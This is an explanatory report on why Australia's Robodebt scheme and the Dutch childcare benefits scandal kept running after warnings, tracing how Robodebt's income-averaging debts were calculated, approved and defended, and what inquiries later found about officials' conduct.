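# Why harmful automated welfare systems kept running: Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and comparable cases

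## Automated debt recovery in welfare agencies, and what counts as persistence

Under Robodebt, the Australian government used tax records and an automatic calculation to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. In that time the government demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a proper legal basis, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a second and much larger round of compensation.

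In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, groups this scandal and Robodebt with an unemployment benefits system in Michigan and a long run of wrongful benefit decisions in Norway as "social security enforcement fiascos". In both Australia and the Netherlands, people had told the government that something was wrong years before the practices ended.

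### Overpayments and how agencies look for them

Many welfare payments shrink as the recipient's income rises, but agencies often pay before they know what that income is. Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and the payments office, Centrelink, bases their payment on that report. Someone who forgets a shift, or reports take-home pay instead of gross, is overpaid. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate of the year's income and childcare hours, and corrects the amount after the year ends. A pay rise in the autumn can turn part of the spring's benefit into a debt.

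Overpayments can occur without dishonesty, and irregular work makes them more likely. In *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, social security researcher Peter Whiteford noted that nearly 40% of Australian casual workers in 2014 did not work the same hours each week, and about 53% had pay that varied between pay periods. Some overpayment is normal in a system like this, and checking for it is part of an agency's job.

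Welfare agencies usually look for overpayments by data matching, which means comparing one agency's records with another's to find discrepancies. Australian welfare agencies have done this for more than thirty years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of a federal investigation into six people involved in Robodebt, describes the steps. The welfare agency obtains another agency's figure for what a person earned, compares it with what the person declared, and investigates any difference.

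A gap between the tax office's income figure and what a recipient reported does not by itself show that the recipient owes a debt. The tax office's figure covers a year, while Australian law ties the benefit to earnings in each fortnight, so an annual total can look suspicious even when the recipient's reports were correct. Before 2015, an experienced compliance officer resolved these discrepancies by hand, asking the employer for details and talking to the recipient.

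Checking matches by hand was slow. In November 2014 a manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, wrote that the tax data had produced matches for 260,000 people for 2013–14. The department had enough staff to review about 30,000 of the riskiest. Her colleagues had just counted 866,857 matches from three earlier years that nobody had started on. This backlog helps explain why the department wanted to automate the checking.

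### A calculation and a score

The two governments used software at different stages of the process. Robodebt calculated a sum of money using a fixed method that was the same for everybody. It spread the year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights (income averaging), compared the result with what the person had reported, and treated the excess as undeclared income. The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning program, the risk classification model, to score benefit applications and produce a list of people whose files staff then checked by hand.

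Bouwmeester describes a Dutch anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm". The algorithm did bring some parents under suspicion, but no parent owed money because of a score alone. The large debts came from what officials did next, mainly under the all-or-nothing rule, which took away the whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid all the childcare costs.

The difference affects how mistakes are found. A person with a year of payslips could check a Robodebt calculation, and because the method never varied, one clear error cast doubt on every debt that relied on it. A biased score is much harder to detect. The Dutch selection fell disproportionately on people from ethnic minorities with a second nationality, as Bouwmeester notes, and nobody could have seen that from a single file.

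Both systems reversed the burden of proof, so that citizens had to disprove debts the agency had only inferred. Under Robodebt, the department invited recipients to rebut the inference and issued a demand if they did not. A manager who had seen the plan in 2014 described it as a way to "place the onus on the individual customer". The claims went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left at least five years earlier. The department had the legal power to ask the employers itself.

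This arrangement also makes errors hard to detect. When an agency treats silence as an admission, it cannot distinguish people who are ill, have moved house or have thrown away their payslips from people who owe the money. Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor, says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the tribunal for benefit disputes dealt with only 5 in every 10,000 of the unlawful debts. It would have been a serious mistake to assume that the rest were correct. Justice Murphy, who approved the first settlement in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), thought it self-evident that the government should have made sure of its legal basis before demanding repayment, because it had much more money, skill and information than the people it pursued.

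### Defining and measuring persistence

Persistence here means that a system keeps running after people with the power to change it have received credible evidence that it is unlawful, inaccurate or harmful. An error doesn't qualify, however long it lasts, if nobody has noticed it or if the only people who have noticed lack that power. For example, a call-centre worker who sees wrong debts all day has no authority to stop the system, and a tribunal member could set aside an individual debt but could not shut down Robodebt. Their objections count once they reach somebody who can stop the practice or take the matter to someone who can.

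Persistence here means the time from the first documented warning that reached someone able to act to the day the practice stopped. Identifying both dates requires judgement, as Robodebt shows.

On 7 November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at the Department of Social Services, wrote that the proposed method was flawed and did not accord with the legislation. His department was responsible for benefit policy and law, while Human Services made the payments. Five days later a branch manager passed on the substance of his objection to several colleagues, including Serena Wilson, who was a deputy secretary of the department from January 2015. The scheme began about eight months after the objection and ended in November 2019, five years after it. The objection was therefore on file for the scheme's entire life of some four years and four months.

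A more lenient count starts at the beginning of 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in July 2023, said that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and that its unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. Justice Beach quoted the Commission on this point in the Federal Court of Australia in 2026 and took much the same view. By this count, the scheme persisted for almost three years.

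Robodebt's end date is open to interpretation. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, made improvements and later resumed it, so the pause counts as part of its persistence. In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the next government, dates the end to 2020, when its predecessor reduced the old debts to zero. November 2019 is the better end date for measuring persistence, because cancelling debts and refunding money repairs harm that has already happened.

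The interval is harder to determine for the Netherlands because the scandal combined several practices that started and stopped at different times. Bouwmeester dates the false fraud labels to 2012–2018. Warnings about childcare benefit go back to 2010, and the all-or-nothing rule lasted until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court abandoned it. The longest possible interval is therefore nine years, which assumes that one of the earliest warnings reached someone who could act on it.

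| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Department of Human Services | Tax authority |
| Years of operation | July 2015 to November 2019 | 2012 to 2018 for the false fraud labels; longer for the repayment rule |
| First serious warning | November 2014, before launch | From 2010 on |
| End | November 2019 | October 2019 for the all-or-nothing rule |
| People affected | About 433,000 with debts from averaging | 26,000 in the early estimate; roughly 42,000 later recognised |

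The last row needs some care because Robodebt figures often mix up debts and people, and one person could receive several debts. Carney counts 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people. The court's figure of 433,000 covers people whose debts relied on averaging, about 381,000 of whom paid a total of A$751 million. The class action was larger, with about 648,000 members, because it also included some 202,000 people whose debts the department had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar records. The Prime Minister of Australia spoke of more than 500,000 victims, which is closer to Carney's number. Carney's total of A$1.751 billion is nearly the same as the court's, so the two counts probably describe the same scheme but differ in whom they include.

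The early Dutch estimate of 26,000 covers parents whom the tax authority wrongly labelled as frauds, while the later figure of roughly 42,000 covers every parent whom the recovery agency recognised as a victim, including those who suffered from the harsh repayment rule without being accused of fraud. More than 69,000 parents applied. By the end of 2025 the agency had paid out a little over €1.7 billion, an average of about €40,400 per recognised parent, which implies the figure of roughly 42,000. That figure should not change much now, because *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the government's progress report for the first half of 2026, describes nearly all the assessments as finished.

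It may be too high, though. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported, citing seven people close to the assessments, that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If those sources are right, the true figure is around 22,000 or lower, not far from the first estimate.

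### Reading old warnings with hindsight

Anyone who reads the files today knows the outcome, and people who know an outcome overestimate how foreseeable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Inquiries add to this effect because investigators search for the emails that turned out to matter and present them together, whereas officials at the time received each one among hundreds of others. When Robodebt went to the cabinet's expenditure committee in March 2015, it was one part of one proposal, and the social services portfolio alone had submitted 51.

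The wording of warnings also matters. Mason's note of November 2014 was blunt, but the formal legal advice of 18 December was a single sentence, to the effect that a debt from averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Readers who know about the court cases take that to mean "unlawful", but a manager reading it in a hurry before Christmas could have taken "may" to mean that the question was still open. Even the email that reached Wilson in November included the branch manager's assurance that Social Services would take the idea off the table, so Wilson could reasonably have regarded the matter as closed.

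In August 2025, two Social Services officials told the National Anti-Corruption Commission what they had thought of the plan in October 2014. One had found it laughable and the other had wanted to swear. Neither said so to Human Services at the time, and the Commission thought that Social Services' outward reaction had probably looked like mild approval. These recollections are weak evidence of how clear the danger was, because they are eleven years old and come from people who know that the scheme ended in disgrace. Documents are better evidence, provided they are read for what the recipient could have understood at the time. Some of them were reassuring. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, although a senior official had misled the Ombudsman's office during that inquiry.

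Later assessments of what officials knew about Robodebt's unlawfulness drew on new evidence as well as hindsight. In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little in the material to show that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and was more inclined to believe in a "stuff-up" than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. By 2026 Justice Beach could take seriously a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew of the unlawfulness or was recklessly indifferent to it. He thought the claim stronger for the years from 2017 on than for 2015.

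### Possible reasons for the delay

One possible reason the people who received the warnings did not stop is that secrecy kept courts, parliaments, journalists and the people in debt from seeing the evidence they needed to force a halt. Another is that responsibility was divided between an office that understood the problem and an office that could fix it, and each could regard it as the other's business. Officials may also, out of routine, have taken their goals, roles and reporting lines as given and not seen a warning that fitted none of them as a reason to act. The rival explanation is that officials who knew or suspected that the practice was unlawful deliberately hid this so that it could go on.

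Secrecy and concealment overlap but differ in intent. The first level of the Australian tribunal did not routinely publish its welfare decisions, which kept them from the public without any official having to hide anything. Withholding legal advice from an ombudsman, however, is concealment. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that, over Robodebt, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015, and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It made no finding of corrupt conduct against the other four people it investigated. Two officials could hardly have kept a scheme of this size going for more than four years unless many others let it run, so even proven concealment leaves much of the delay unexplained.

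## Robodebt: how the debts were calculated and how the scheme was approved, 2014–2016

### From a year's pay to a debt

Robodebt took the pay that an employer had reported to the tax office for a worker in one financial year and divided it by the number of fortnights in the employment period the employer had given, which was often the whole year, or 26 fortnights. Where this average differed from what the person had declared to Centrelink, Human Services asked the person to go online and explain. If the person did not respond, or the department did not accept the response, the system used the average to recalculate the benefit for each fortnight and raised a debt for the difference.

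People who answered the letter could end up in the same position. In its overview of the scheme, in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission described recipients who logged on and confirmed their employer's name and their earnings, as the letter instructed. Both were correct for the year, but nobody warned these people that the department would spread the earnings over the whole period, including months when they had no job.

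The department added a 10 per cent penalty, which it called a recovery fee. It deducted the debt from current benefits where it could. People who no longer received benefits had to arrange repayments, and those who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refunds.

Under the older manual checks, compliance officers chose about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. Welfare agencies had used averaging since at least the mid-1990s, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, but officers used it only when a full investigation had left them without enough information. Robodebt used averaging without a full investigation first.

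Human Services also made it harder to reach a person who could help. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. At least when the scheme began, the department's website advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back about five years.

### A simplified example

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no pay. The year's pay is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 without work. Suppose also that benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$100 (the real income tests were more complicated). An income of A$1,000 would then reduce the benefit by half of A$900, or A$450. The person owes nothing, but the system calculates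 an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, a total of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty.

Two other workers with the same annual pay would fare differently:

| Worker | Actual pay | Declared while on benefit | Average | Debt raised, before penalty | Debt really owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a year of work, then benefit | A$2,000 for 13 fortnights, then nothing | A$0 for 13 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$0 |
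| Steady part-time work, honest reports | A$1,000 for 26 fortnights | A$1,000 for 26 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Steady part-time work, pay under-reported | A$1,000 for 26 fortnights | A$600 for 26 fortnights | A$1,000 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

Averaging gives the right answer for both steady earners. The honest one owes nothing, and the other owes exactly half of the A$400 that went undeclared each fortnight. But the tax record shows A$26,000 for all three people, so it cannot distinguish the worker who lost a job from the one who under-reported. If the employer of the worker who lost a job had supplied the real dates of employment, the system would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight worked and nothing to the rest, and no debt would have appeared.

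### Why the law required fortnightly figures

Under the Social Security Act 1991, a person's benefit for a fortnight depends on the income they "first earned, derived or received" in that fortnight. The purpose is to help people when they have little or no money, so someone out of work in March can get support then, even after earning well in September. Averaging counts some of September's wages as March income, which makes the March benefit look like an overpayment. Whiteford, in The Conversation, called this completely inconsistent with the social security policies Australian governments had developed since the 1980s.

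An average also cannot prove a debt, because dividing a person's annual income by 26 does not show what they earned in any particular fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither gave accurate results nor complied with the Act. The penalty had even less support, because it required a finding that the person had failed to report a change in income. The Commission found no sign that anyone had considered the grounds for charging it.

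Some Human Services officials believed that the law allowed averaging. In June 2014 Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch, wrote that section 1068-G8 of the Act permitted it. He thought the only obstacle was a departmental policy that kept averaging as a last resort, and that the government's deregulation agenda offered a way to change that policy. Colleagues repeated his reading of the Act in October 2014 and January 2015. They wrote this in private emails to one another, which suggests that they meant it. It is therefore hard to say that everyone who built the scheme knowingly broke the law, though they passed up several chances to find out whether they were right.

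### The plan and its critics in 2014

Ryman's branch had been working on the idea since January 2014. In April he asked colleagues why the department needed any further verification before it used data from a trusted third party. In July John Barnett, one of the department's lawyers, raised concerns about the accuracy of the debts and suggested a remedy: "refer to possible debt, don't quote values". Ryman replied that this would appear to defeat the purpose. Compliance staff and lawyers eventually agreed that inaccurate debts were an existing risk, and that internal review and appeals dealt with it. Review and appeals were a poor safeguard for a scheme aimed at hundreds of thousands of people, very few of whom would reach a tribunal.

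In November the branch tested averaging on 2010–11 data, and the method produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. A December paper recorded that averaging increased debts by about 13%. Neither figure measured how many people actually owed money. The December draft of the budget proposal included a checklist on which staff had marked that the legal risk had been assessed and that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that any Human Services lawyer had been consulted about the draft or the checklist.

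Social Services had meanwhile reached the opposite conclusion. In a note of 7 November 2014, David Mason wrote that averaging did not accord with the legislation. He also could not see how the government would defend such debts in a tribunal or court, particularly when Human Services had the power to ask employers for the missing details. He advised that Social Services could not let an averaged debt reach a tribunal, and that the process might discourage people from appealing.

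The formal legal advice took almost six more weeks, arriving on 18 December as the single hedged sentence about averaged debts and "the legislative framework". Nobody at Social Services passed it on before the Christmas break. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Human Services received the November advice at the time either. Human Services, which was designing the scheme, therefore appears to have ended the year without hearing the main objection to it.

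### January 2015: the objection reaches Human Services

Scott Morrison became Minister for Social Services on 23 December 2014. A week later he asked Kathryn Campbell, the most senior official at Human Services, for options to strengthen the integrity of welfare spending, especially against fraud. His government had come to office promising to control the budget and reduce debt, and in January he said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". Human Services already had a plan to use averaging, which it now estimated would save A$1.2 billion, more than enough to pay for every other proposal in the brief it was preparing for him.

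In written comments on 20 January, Social Services told Human Services that its lawyers had confirmed the method did not accord with social security legislation. The warning was credible, and it demonstrably reached the people who could still change the design.

Ryman drafted a rebuttal the next day. He argued that no legislation prescribed how to calculate a debt, and that the department already averaged income when it could not get information from an employer. He asked two colleagues to check his reasoning, writing "Hand on heart time – any exposure?" One replied that she did not think so. On 22 January another colleague drafted a question asking the department's lawyers whether anything prevented the new process from using averaged income. Ryman told her to hold it, because he thought they were "very safe" on the policy advice they had. The legal advice that Human Services had obtained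 a week earlier covered online notices and what the department could do if someone failed to respond, but not whether averaging was lawful.

That same day, managers from the two departments discussed the plan by phone. Andrew Whitecross, who handled means-testing policy at Social Services, said that averaging alone could not establish an overpayment. He said it could identify possible discrepancies, but only for people who had been on benefit for the entire period that the tax data covered. The worker in the example who lost a job halfway through the year would not have been in that group.

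According to Whitecross, Mark Withnell, the Human Services general manager, did not dispute these criticisms. Nobody contradicted Whitecross's account before the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Withnell answered that his department lacked the staff to collect the evidence Whitecross wanted, and that it would not achieve the A$1.2 billion saving if it excluded small discrepancies and people who had been on benefit for only part of the period. Part of the promised saving therefore depended on the cases in which averaging was least reliable.

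Whitecross came away expecting to hear no more about the plan. At 4:27 that afternoon, Withnell sent a new version of the proposal to Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary supervising the brief. He said he had tried to tighten the proposal and make it clearer. He had removed every reference to averaging and to the need for new legislation.

Social Services restored the point about legislation, but in a weaker form. On 23 January Whitecross drafted an email calling it "pretty fatal" that parliament could not change the rules retrospectively. After Golightly complained about how forceful her counterparts' comments were, Whitecross softened them to say that the approach would involve legislative change and that questions might arise about making it retrospective. The final brief, dated 12 February, included Social Services' advice that the initiative would need legislative change, but did not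 mention averaging by name.

Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that Human Services should develop the package and continue working with Social Services on the policy and legislative changes.

### How the legal problem disappeared before Cabinet

New legislation would have been difficult to pass. The Royal Commission pointed out that parliament would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and that both parliament and the public would probably have resisted. Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services, had written a note on 2 February asking what the department could do without new legislation.

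Serena Wilson of Social Services testified that Golightly contacted her around 25 February and said that Morrison wanted the plan to go ahead in a way that required no legislation. Wilson said she replied that the way income was calculated could not change without an amendment. Her account of Morrison's wishes rests on her memory of what Golightly told her.

On 27 February Withnell went to Social Services and told two of its managers, Murray Kimber and Paul McBride, that a "revised proposal" would not use averaging to calculate debts. In evidence, Withnell admitted saying this and McBride confirmed it. Scott Britton, a colleague who had come with Withnell, did not remember hearing it and said it would have surprised him, because he had always understood averaging to be the essence of the plan.

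After the meeting, Withnell had the draft for Cabinet rewritten. Ryman deleted a sentence explaining that the department would distribute income equally over the period of employment. He replaced it with an assurance that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed" or how overpayments were calculated. The checklist now recorded that the proposal required no legislation.

Very little else in the proposal changed. It still involved 866,857 reviews, and the expected gross saving fell only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission therefore did not find it credible that anyone closely involved believed averaging had been dropped. That inference is persuasive for the Human Services officials who knew where the saving came from, but less so for Social Services managers, because Withnell had just told them that averaging had been dropped.

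Even so, some of their staff remained suspicious. On 2 March a policy officer noted that the "no" on the checklist did not match his understanding. Two days later a Social Services lawyer advised that the package would clearly need at least some legislative amendments. On 5 March Kimber emailed Britton that this had to be included in the proposal. Britton acknowledged the email, but Human Services did not change the proposal.

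Administrative confusion helped the misleading version of the proposal get approved. One warning from Social Services sat with a budget officer for three days, and another apparently never reached Ryman. The Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, advised that the proposals required no legislation to authorise the *spending*, and Human Services may have misread that as confirmation that averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that budget proposals state separately whether they need legislation to operate lawfully.

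On 24 March Social Services sent over a list of possible legal changes. The list included none for income matching, and Ryman took the omission as agreement. Wilson had not seen the warnings of early March. She read the assurance that nothing would change and concluded that Human Services had accepted her department's objection.

Cabinet's expenditure committee approved the proposal on 25 March 2015 without being warned that it might need new legislation. According to an email McBride sent the day before, the prime minister's department supported the proposal but the finance department did not. Committee members worked mainly from the finance department's summary, known as a Green Brief, and gave the attached proposals little attention. Morrison told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that the committee met constantly for six to eight weeks before each budget, for four to six hours at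 a time.

The whole package, which also included a fraud taskforce with seconded federal police, was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. In its estimate, Human Services had counted discrepancies across three years as if each were likely to yield money. But the Royal Commission observed that officers had already reviewed the most promising 20,000 or so files for each year and had probably recovered most of the recoverable money. Social Services had warned in January that the figures were at the high end and might not be realistic.

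### The findings on Withnell and Morrison

The Royal Commission found that Withnell knew averaging remained part of the plan and that Social Services had advised it was unlawful, yet did nothing to ensure that Cabinet was properly informed. It also described him as a central figure in the wording of the proposal. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the proposal was being prepared. That deception probably mattered most, because Social Services was the department most likely to stop the plan on legal grounds, and its senior managers relaxed once they believed averaging had been dropped.

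The inquiries disagreed about Morrison. The Royal Commission found that he had "allowed cabinet to be misled" (Brown, *Morrison rejects robodebt royal commission findings*). The February brief had told him that Social Services thought legislation was necessary. A few weeks later he took a proposal to Cabinet that supposedly needed none, and he had done nothing to make sure that the two departments had completed the legislative work he had approved.

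Deputy Commissioner Kilgour, who decided the matter for the National Anti-Corruption Commission, did not accept that the minister should have noticed the problem. She reasoned that ministers were expected to rely on their departments and the papers in front of them, and that he had done so. She attributed his failure to detect the problem to both departments, particularly Social Services, because they had not told ministers that the law had to change.

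The dispute is about how much a minister should remember and check. The February brief gave Morrison a reason to ask what had become of the legislation. But the budget process was supposed to bring details like the missing warning to ministers' attention, and officials had given a false assurance instead. The 2026 decision also addressed whether he had been dishonest or acted in bad faith, which is harder to establish than carelessness.

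The Royal Commission and the later investigation also differed over his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. The Royal Commission rejected this evidence as untrue, in a passage that the minister Bill Shorten read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The investigation heard evidence of a long-standing practice of averaging as a last resort, which gave his testimony some support. The two conclusions can be reconciled, because the Royal Commission was referring to averaging "as contemplated in the executive minute", the formal name for the February brief. Officials had averaged incomes for decades, but they had done so after a thorough examination by a compliance officer, a step the new plan removed.

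Morrison has rejected the Royal Commission's findings throughout. In his 2023 *Speech to Parliament on the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, he said he had been entitled to assume that officials had met their obligation to advise him properly. After the corruption inquiry reported, he wrote in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that it had cleared him of misleading Cabinet. He expressed sympathy for those affected and blamed the failures of his time as minister on inaccurate departmental advice. He argued that events would have gone very differently if Social Services had not withheld its view that the scheme needed legislation.

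Morrison also claimed that implementation began after he had left the portfolio, and that the original submission had included a pilot as a safeguard. The first claim is true of the online system but not of the whole scheme. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, from the report of its Robodebt taskforce, dates the start to July 2015 and counts the manual version as part of the scheme. Morrison did not move to the Treasury until that September.

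### The pilot and the launch of 2016

The pilot went ahead, but it did little to protect anyone. Human Services staff began work on it in April 2015, within weeks of the Cabinet committee's decision. On 24 April one of them emailed the department's means-test section to ask it to approve the process. He explained plainly that if a person did not respond, the department would spread their total pay evenly across the fortnights of their employment. The section's director replied on 1 May that she supported this as long as people could declare their income for each fortnight and averaging was "the last resort".

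Using averaging as a "last resort" had once meant using it only after an officer had questioned the recipient and the employer. Under Robodebt, it meant using averaging when the recipient failed to supply the evidence, without the department approaching the employer.

During 2015, staff ran the pilot and a manual version of the scheme. They handled each case themselves but used the tax data to raise a debt when a person didn't respond. Only about 40% of the people they wrote to made contact, so Human Services could expect that most people pursued through an automated system would receive debts based on averages. According to the Royal Commission, nobody properly evaluated either trial before the full launch. The government had already extended the measure to two more financial years in its late 2015 budget update.

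The online system, the Online Compliance Intervention, opened in July 2016 with a limited release, the last part of which involved about 1,000 people. In September the department began full operation, sending 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

It did so with known problems unresolved. The software sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when an employer's name appeared differently in two records. Nobody had tested the screens on members of the public, because the department had scheduled that for 2017. People had trouble uploading documents, and at times the whole platform stopped working.

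Many letters went to old postal addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. Some people first learned of their debt when a collector contacted them. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so those who opened them could not see that the department had averaged their pay. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's figures, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged earnings, 76% of everyone the online system had dealt with.

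## Robodebt: the warnings of 2017 to 2019 and the end of the scheme

### Staff, claimants and the press

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, objected to the scheme months before the online system opened. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk that staff had to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she thought amounted to fraud, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She then went to her director and assistant director, but the scheme went ahead unchanged. None of the people she contacted could have stopped a measure Cabinet had approved, though any of them could have passed her objection to someone who could.

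By December 2016 complaints about the scheme had reached the newspapers. LSJ describes already struggling families who received debt notices at Christmas. That month the tax office also wrote to Human Services with concerns about how the department was using tax office data. The tax office had some leverage, because its officers commit an offence if they disclose a taxpayer's information for a purpose the law does not allow, but it kept supplying the data. The Royal Commission later doubted whether Human Services had told the tax office enough about the scheme for those disclosures to be lawful, according to a summary of its findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

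Christian Porter, the Minister for Social Services, was covering over the holidays for Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services. Porter knew that the scheme averaged people's income, and he defended it in public. The Royal Commission thought he should at least have told his department to show him any legal advice it held, which would have included the 2014 advice against averaging.

Tudge returned in early January and heard from the head of the Australian Council of Social Service, the national body for welfare organisations. She complained about practical problems with the system, averaging itself and the reversed burden of proof. Tudge dealt with some of the practical problems but did nothing about averaging or the burden of proof. The Royal Commission accepted that he felt bound by Cabinet's decision, but pointed out that he could still have investigated the problems and taken them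 to a more senior minister.

Human Services used the pause of January 2017 to improve the letters and the procedure. In February it renamed the program and began requiring staff to take a manual step before the system calculated a debt from an average. From February to August it also stopped applying averages to people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished a review. It then resumed the practice. Over the next three financial years, it used averaging in between 52% and 66% of the debts.

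Much of the public argument in January 2017 was about the letters that had not led to a debt. The department had disclosed that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called the remainder a 20% error rate, and the department insisted that a letter asking for information was not an error. Most of the harm, however, was among the 80%, many of whom had a debt only because the department had averaged their pay.

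On 25 January Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, emailed her staff telling them that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor replied the same day that this was misleading. Campbell could have had someone check the claim with a compliance officer who did the work, but she did not engage with Taylor's reply. The Royal Commission found that Campbell's statement to staff was false. Taylor retired that July, according to The Canberra Times.

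The department's media staff answered journalists with a fixed set of lines to get the criticism "shut down as quickly as possible". Tudge tried to discourage complaints by using individual recipients' information in the press. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of his power.

### The legal question inside Human Services

On 6 January 2017, while Campbell was on leave, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice on whether the scheme's use of averaging was lawful. The department had never obtained advice on this use of averaging, and its lawyers took steps to engage the Australian Government Solicitor. Campbell returned before any advice arrived. The Royal Commission found that she told officers to stop work on the request because she was worried that the Ombudsman might learn that the scheme was unlawful.

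On 23 January one of the department's own lawyers sent the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, advice that the legislation did not permit averaging to calculate debts. Musolino testified that she had left a colleague to review the material. The Royal Commission rejected this and found that she had probably read the advice. She had a duty to tell Campbell in writing that the legal position was weak and that the department should get an independent opinion. She never did, and the Commission inferred that she knew her superiors did not want to hear it.

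The Office of Legal Services Coordination, which oversees the government's legal work, had asked that same month whether the scheme raised a significant legal issue. Its staff suspected that it did, but Musolino assured them in an unrecorded conversation that it did not, and they did not pursue the matter. They also did not ask Social Services, which held the 2014 advice and would have had trouble giving the same assurance.

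### The Ombudsman's investigation

In early January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on its own initiative. The office could compel departments to hand over documents and answer questions. It could also get its own legal advice or try to have the legal question referred to the tribunal.

On 16 January three officials from Social Services, including Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, met the Ombudsman's staff. The officials had learned that the investigation would cover whether the scheme followed the legislation. The Royal Commission found that all three knew about the 2014 advice and did not mention it.

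Two days later Social Services asked Anne Pulford, the lawyer who had approved the 2014 advice, to reconsider averaging. This time she advised that the department could lawfully use it as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from the official who requested it had influenced Pulford.

On 19 February, the Ombudsman's office asked for the legal basis of averaging. Pulford told her colleagues that the request also covered the 2014 advice, and on 23 February a Social Services official drafted a reply with both documents attached. The department sent only the 2017 advice. Wilson later testified that she could not remember who had decided this and that it might have been her or Halbert. The Royal Commission concluded that Wilson had made the decision.

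The omission came to light almost at once, because Human Services had given the Ombudsman's office the brief that Scott Morrison signed in February 2015, which mentioned legislative change. An investigator wrote to Social Services on 24 February to ask about this. On 1 March, Social Services sent both pieces of advice in a single document and explained why they differed. It claimed that Human Services had adjusted the process in 2015 in response to its concerns, and that the 2014 advice had dealt with a different proposal. Neither claim was true. Social Services withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the second claim was false. Human Services did not hand over the advice that its own lawyers had written in January.

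In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution, because a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and could not have admitted key statements that witnesses had made to the investigation. The Royal Commission had made a similar finding against Halbert, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that neither she, Campbell nor Musolino had engaged in corrupt conduct. That clears all three of corruption as the 2022 Act defines it, but does not settle whether they dealt properly with the warnings they received.

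By 1 March, the Ombudsman's office had the 2014 advice, conflicting newer advice, and a ministerial brief stating that the law would have to change. It had good reason to get an independent legal opinion, but accepted the department's explanation instead. It also relied heavily on a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, who wrote that his department was satisfied that the scheme complied with the legislation. Pratt did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether there was any legal advice.

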